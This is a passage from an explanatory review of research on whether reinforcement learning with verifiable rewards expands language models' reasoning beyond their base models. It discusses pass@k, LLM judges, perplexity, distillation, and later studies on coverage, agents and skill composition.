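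The judge is the weak point of this study. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes and sometimes gives conflicting verdicts on the same chain. Requiring three favourable verdicts sharply reduces false approvals only if the judge's errors are independent. They may not be, because a model that misses a flaw once may well miss it again. The judge may also give higher scores to the trained model's style. Its instructions list missing steps as an error, and it rejected a MATH500 solution that found the right maximum without proving that no larger value exists. A base model that writes brief solutions would therefore score lower even when its ideas are sound.

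Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) partly address this in the conference version of the paper. They read cases where a model had a few correct answers but the judge had rejected every chain, and they agreed with the rejections. This is a good way to find base-model solutions that the judge dismissed unfairly, but it can't find bad chains that the judge accepted. They also tested models on code, where they consider ordinary pass@k reliable. The AceReason model beat its starting model on most of six LiveCodeBench versions, and a second RL-trained model, Skywork-OR1, beat the same starting model on version 6.

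So lucky answers explain part of the base model's strength on AIME at large k, at least for this pair of 32-billion-parameter models. They don't explain the results on MATH500 or Minerva, where checking the reasoning showed no comparable advantage for the trained model.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers could improve reasoning. Let p be the share of sampled chains that are correct, α the chance that a correct chain gives the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. For a large group of samples, the average GRPO advantages are

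correct chains: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed chains: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If correct chains lead to right answers more often than flawed ones do, training makes them more probable on average. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a correct chain gets an average advantage of +1.46 and a flawed one gets −0.36. A flawed chain that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward, so training can reinforce bad reasoning too.

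This argument is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view. It shows why correct chains that the model already samples become more frequent, but if p is zero, there are none to reinforce.

### What perplexity can and cannot show

The list of solved problems can't reveal whether two models reach the same answer in the same way. To compare the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a response y of T tokens to a problem x, it is

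PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) )

where the sum runs over all T tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means that a typical token had a probability of one half.

Yue et al. picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its SimpleRL-Zoo version. They also collected eight responses from OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. They then computed the perplexity of each response under the base model. Lower perplexity means that the base model assigns the text a higher probability per token. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's range. Yue et al. took this to mean that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses itself.

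Saying that a solution was "already in the base model's distribution", however, is only informative if its probability was large enough to matter. A language model gives every text some probability, including o1's solutions and proofs that no one has found yet. In practice, sampling settings do exclude some texts. With a top-p of 0.95, a text that needs even one token from the least likely 5% of the probability mass may never appear, however many samples one draws.

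Perplexity doesn't directly measure how likely the base model is to reach a given solution. That likelihood is the combined probability of all the texts that express the solution, and perplexity is calculated from only one of them. A response of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10^−79, but the responses the base model does write are about as improbable, so a tiny probability for one text doesn't mean the solution is out of reach. The comparison shows that the trained model writes text typical of the base model, but not that the base model is likely to reach the same solutions.

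Averaging over tokens can also hide how unlikely the decisive steps are. A 1,000-token solution might contain ten decisive tokens that each have a probability of one in 1,000 under the base model, while the other 990 each have a probability of 99%. Its perplexity would be only 1.08, although the base model would make all ten decisive choices about once in 10^30 attempts. Repeating the question or padding the answer with predictable phrases lowers perplexity in the same way.

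The choice of problems limits the test further. The trained model solved no AIME 2024 problems that the base model hadn't, so the perplexity test had no apparent gain to examine. The five MATH500 problems that only the trained model solved, or problem 430 from LiveCodeBench, would have been better choices.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation raises the probability of each token in the teacher model's text, so the student can learn from a solution that it would almost never have written itself. RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only after the model samples it. Yue and colleagues suggest that this is why RLVR stays close to the base model. There are so many possible texts that a model can find rewards only by relying on what it learned in pretraining, and a response that strays far from that is usually nonsense.

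To test whether distillation differs from RLVR, Yue et al. compared pass@k for the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and three models trained from it: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1; Oat-Zero-7B, trained with RLVR; and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the developer's own fine-tuned version, included as a further baseline. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k, including the large values where RL-trained models usually fall behind. Yue et al. concluded that distillation can add new reasoning patterns and expand the range of problems a model can solve.

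One example is enough to show that distillation can do this, but not that distillation and reinforcement learning differ in kind, because the two students learned from very different sources. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 100 times as many as the distilled student, and it learned far more in pretraining. Oat-Zero-7B had only its own attempts and a score for each. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of a strong teacher than of a difference between the two training methods. Pass@k also counts attempts rather than tokens, so a student that learns to write longer solutions gets more computation per attempt.

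DeepSeek trained the teacher, R1, with reinforcement learning, which also makes the source of the student's gain harder to identify. If that training gave R1 reasoning that its base model lacked, some of the student's gain came from reinforcement learning. If it only made reasoning the base model already had more reliable, the gain came from the larger model's pretraining. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing R1 with its base model.

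A cleaner test would use a teacher closer in size to the student. Wen and colleagues come closer to this in the 2026 version of their paper. They fine-tuned models on chains of thought from different stages of an RLVR run and judged the chains by how well the resulting models did on test problems. The chains improved as training went on, and fine-tuning on them reproduced the RL-trained model's performance on new problems. In this experiment, reinforcement learning produced the better reasoning and distillation passed it on. High test accuracy doesn't by itself mean wider coverage at large k, but the result makes it hard to treat the two methods as opposites.

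Developers can also use both methods in sequence, and Yue et al. suggest that distillation may give reinforcement learning a better starting point. AceReason applied reinforcement learning to the same distilled 7-billion-parameter model that Yue et al. had used to show what distillation adds, and the model's coverage on LiveCodeBench rose again.

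## How was the paper received, and what have later studies found?

In July 2025, Yue and colleagues received a best paper award at the AI for Math workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. NeurIPS (2025), also a large machine-learning conference, then named the paper one of its three best paper runners-up. The NeurIPS award committee praised a "masterfully executed and critically important negative finding". The committee treated it as a general finding that RLVR makes sampling more efficient without expanding the base model's reasoning capacity.

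### What the authors claim

Yue and colleagues have described their claim more narrowly than the committee did. On the question-and-answer page, they deny claiming that reinforcement learning cannot take reasoning beyond the base model, and in their NeurIPS talk they limited the conclusion to "current RLVR in the open-source community". But they also write on the same page that if the base model can't solve a problem, the RL-trained model can't either, which gives the committee's broad reading some support. Their own results contain exceptions to that statement, such as the five MATH500 problems that only the trained model solved.

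Yue and colleagues also changed their wording between versions. In April 2025, they wrote that RLVR training "does not, in fact, elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns", and that RLVR alone might not be enough to extend the boundary of reasoning. In the NeurIPS abstract, they referred to "current training" rather than RLVR training, and concluded that current methods have not realised the full potential of reinforcement learning. They named continued scaling and interaction with an environment over many turns as ways forward.

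Other claims became stronger. The April abstract said that base models "can achieve a comparable or even higher" pass@k at large k, while the later one says that their pass@k is higher. The April version also said that "most" of the trained models' reasoning abilities were already in the base models, while the later version says that those abilities are "bounded" by the base model. The April wording fits the comparison of six algorithms better, since several trained models matched or slightly outscored the base model.

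### Learning something new and still losing at large k

Critics soon objected that pass@k at large k rewards variety as well as skill. Suppose each problem on a benchmark can be solved by only one of ten approaches. The base model picks an approach at random and carries it out correctly 20% of the time, so it solves each problem in 2% of attempts. After training, the model carries out any approach correctly 90% of the time, but it always picks the same approach to a given problem, and that approach is right for 60% of the problems. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 54%, but its pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 60% because it never tries the right approach to the other 40% of problems.

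Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for newly solved problems that a falling pass@k might hide. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 passes and tested it during training on 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, with 256 attempts at each. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of these problems. The trained model solved 70 of those 265 after two passes, but only 38 after all 20. By the end of training, it also failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

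The losses are better established than the gains. If a model's success rate on a problem stays the same, five correct answers will all fall in the second of two equal samples only about 3% of the time. At the end of training, three of the newly solved problems had at least five correct answers from the trained model, while 32 of the lost problems had had at least five from the base model. Chance alone would produce about equal numbers of each. After two passes, 43 of the 70 newly solved problems had only one correct answer, which could just as easily have appeared in the base model's sample.

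Yuan and colleagues explain the losses as a side effect of training on problems the model already solves some of the time. If one of eight sampled solutions is correct, the observed success rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can hardly raise pass@256. It can also make the model's solutions less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems.

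To test this, Yuan and colleagues had the current model write eight solutions to each problem at every training step, and updated it using only the problems where all eight were wrong. A problem dropped out whenever at least one of its eight new solutions was correct, and it could come back later. Since the model learns nothing under GRPO from a group of eight wrong solutions, they gave each wrong solution a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, which would have cancelled it. Each update therefore made the sampled wrong solutions less likely and left more probability for everything else, including any correct solutions.

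This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, although it never rewarded a correct solution. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. This is good evidence that the choice of problems affects coverage, but it doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems the base model couldn't. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts will still fail eight times in a row 87% of the time, so the selection includes many problems the model can already solve occasionally.

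Yuan and colleagues then built a full training method that gives most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. The table compares the pass@256, in percent, of this method and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.2 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 53.3 |
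| REINFORCE | 92.0 | 68.7 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| Weighted training | 96.6 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

Weighted training also raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 37.1%, close to the 39.6% that GRPO reached. Much of the lost coverage therefore seems avoidable with a modest reduction in accuracy. The evidence that training expands the range of problems a model can solve is weaker. The only sizeable gain in coverage over the base model is three of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, and each method had a single training run.

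Zhou argues that rare correct solutions disappear before training has rewarded them, and proposes a different remedy for the same kind of problem. The method samples eight solutions to each problem from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If all eight are wrong, a KL penalty replaces the GRPO update and keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. Across three training runs, the method reached a pass@1 of 29.0% on the Omni-MATH test set, compared with 25.1% for GRPO alone. Its pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO alone and 69.1% for the base model.

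These figures need replication. Zhou's first GRPO run matches Yue and colleagues' GRPO results to the decimal on both Omni-MATH and MATH500, at k = 1 and at k = 256. An exact match on all four numbers would be very unlikely, because Zhou reports training for 1,000 updates and Yue and colleagues' figures come from step 150. Zhou also counts an average of 654 lost problems among those that the base model rarely solves, but 201 among all problems. The two counts can't come from the same set of problems, since a subset can't contain more lost problems than the whole set.

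### Changes inside the model

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined whether RLVR changes a model's internal processing, which counting solved problems cannot show. They used 13 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions to GSM8K problems, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal activations.

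Bangera and Gupta scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the added-3 error, the scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 checkpoints, a spread smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Another probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changes which answers the model gives but not how it represents reasoning errors.

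That conclusion holds for a narrow case. The first checkpoint is from step 200, so the study has no measurement from before RLVR and would miss any early change. Accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the checkpoints, which leaves little improvement to explain. Recognising a planted arithmetic error is a small part of reasoning, and a model could learn new ways to plan a solution without getting better at spotting such errors. Coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three of the 128 problems tested. A rise in coverage can't show that the knowledge was already there, although Bangera and Gupta take it as proof.

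### Tasks with many steps

Another early objection concerns long tasks. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. For practical purposes, the trained model can do something new, even though each step was already easy for the base model to produce.

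A model could hardly learn this through RLVR on the full task, because almost none of its attempts would succeed and be rewarded. It could learn from shorter tasks. With four steps, the base model succeeds 6% of the time, so a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 40% of the time. Training could then move on to longer tasks as the model carries out the steps more reliably.

The usual reply is that making each step more reliable can improve a model only up to a limit. Reliability can't exceed 100% per step, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time still fails about half of all 69-step tasks. If a 20-step task needs one step that the base model never produces, making the other 19 reliable won't help. The limit may still be far above what the base model can do in practice.

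One critic tried a rough check with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. Between GPT-4 and o1, that length grew slightly less when a success in any of eight attempts counted than when models had only one attempt, and the difference could have been noise. The critic had expected barely half as much growth with eight attempts as with one if reinforcement learning were the only cause. But o1 may also have had a better base model, so the check can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

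Experiments with agents test the argument more directly. An agent is a model that acts over several turns, for instance by calling a search tool and reading the results. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small set of paragraphs. They gave the starting model and the trained agent 64 attempts each per test question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director, the trained agent solved 81 and the starting model solved 77.

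The curves crossed in the opposite direction from Yue and colleagues' result. The starting model was slightly ahead with one attempt, by 36.3% to 33.5%, and the trained agent overtook it at about four attempts. However, the trained agent's final lead comes from solving five questions that the starting model didn't and missing one that it did, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. In a control test on 100 MATH500 problems without a search tool, each model solved three problems that the other didn't.

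Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned the starting model on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, and its coverage fell to 73. The RL-trained agent solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the agent missed. This difference is much harder to attribute to chance. Training on solutions from another source therefore doesn't always widen coverage, although it did in Yue and colleagues' distillation example.

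In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several kinds of task, including moving across a grid (FrozenLake), revising code after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). The trained agents solved more tasks than their starting models at every number of attempts up to 128. The result held for three training algorithms and for models from two other families.

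The lead depended on how many turns the model could take in each attempt. The table shows pass@8, in percent, for the 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO, with a quarter of the maximum number of turns and with the full maximum.

| Task | Before, quarter of turns | After, quarter of turns | Before, all turns | After, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
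| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Zhu and colleagues then compared single steps taken from the same situation. The trained agent chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake, but in 67.3% and 65.7% after a deliberately inserted mistake. So the agents did become better at long tasks, as the 20-step argument predicts, but mainly by getting better at recovering from mistakes, which takes extra turns. The argument instead assumes that every step becomes more reliable and that one mistake ruins the attempt.

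### Combining known skills

Whether reinforcement learning can widen a model's range also depends on what pretraining covered, and nobody outside the developers knows what data went into models like Qwen2.5. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models. (This Yue is Xiang Yue, who did not work on the earlier paper.) The models had only 100 million parameters and learned from artificial word problems that took between two and ten arithmetic operations to solve. Zhang and colleagues then trained them with GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

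Zhang and colleagues found that on problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The base model could still solve some problems of this length within 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when the training problems are just beyond what pretraining covered, and that Yue and colleagues saw no gain because pretraining already covers standard mathematics and coding well.

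The models still needed some exposure to the basics during pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often a second type of story appeared in the pretraining data, always in its simplest two-operation form. When these examples made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to the new stories. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

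This account fits the SimpleRL-Zoo models, which trained on fairly easy problems, better than it fits the Omni-MATH runs. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails on the first attempt but can solve given many attempts. Most Omni-MATH problems are like this for Qwen2.5-7B, yet coverage fell after training on them. Repetition may explain part of the difference, because the longest Omni-MATH run repeated the same 2,000 problems many times, while Zhang and colleagues used 200,000 training samples.

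Two studies of how models combine skills reach different results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had in training and build expressions with structures they had not seen before. They learned to combine two sub-calculations of similar size before they learned long chains, and some kinds of chain remained difficult.

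In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain sub-problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains. Models that had seen two-part problems improved on problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the separate skills but had never seen them combined did not improve, probably because a model that never chains sub-problems almost never solves a three-part problem, so training has almost no correct answers to reward. This result conflicts with a 2025 finding by Lifan Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.
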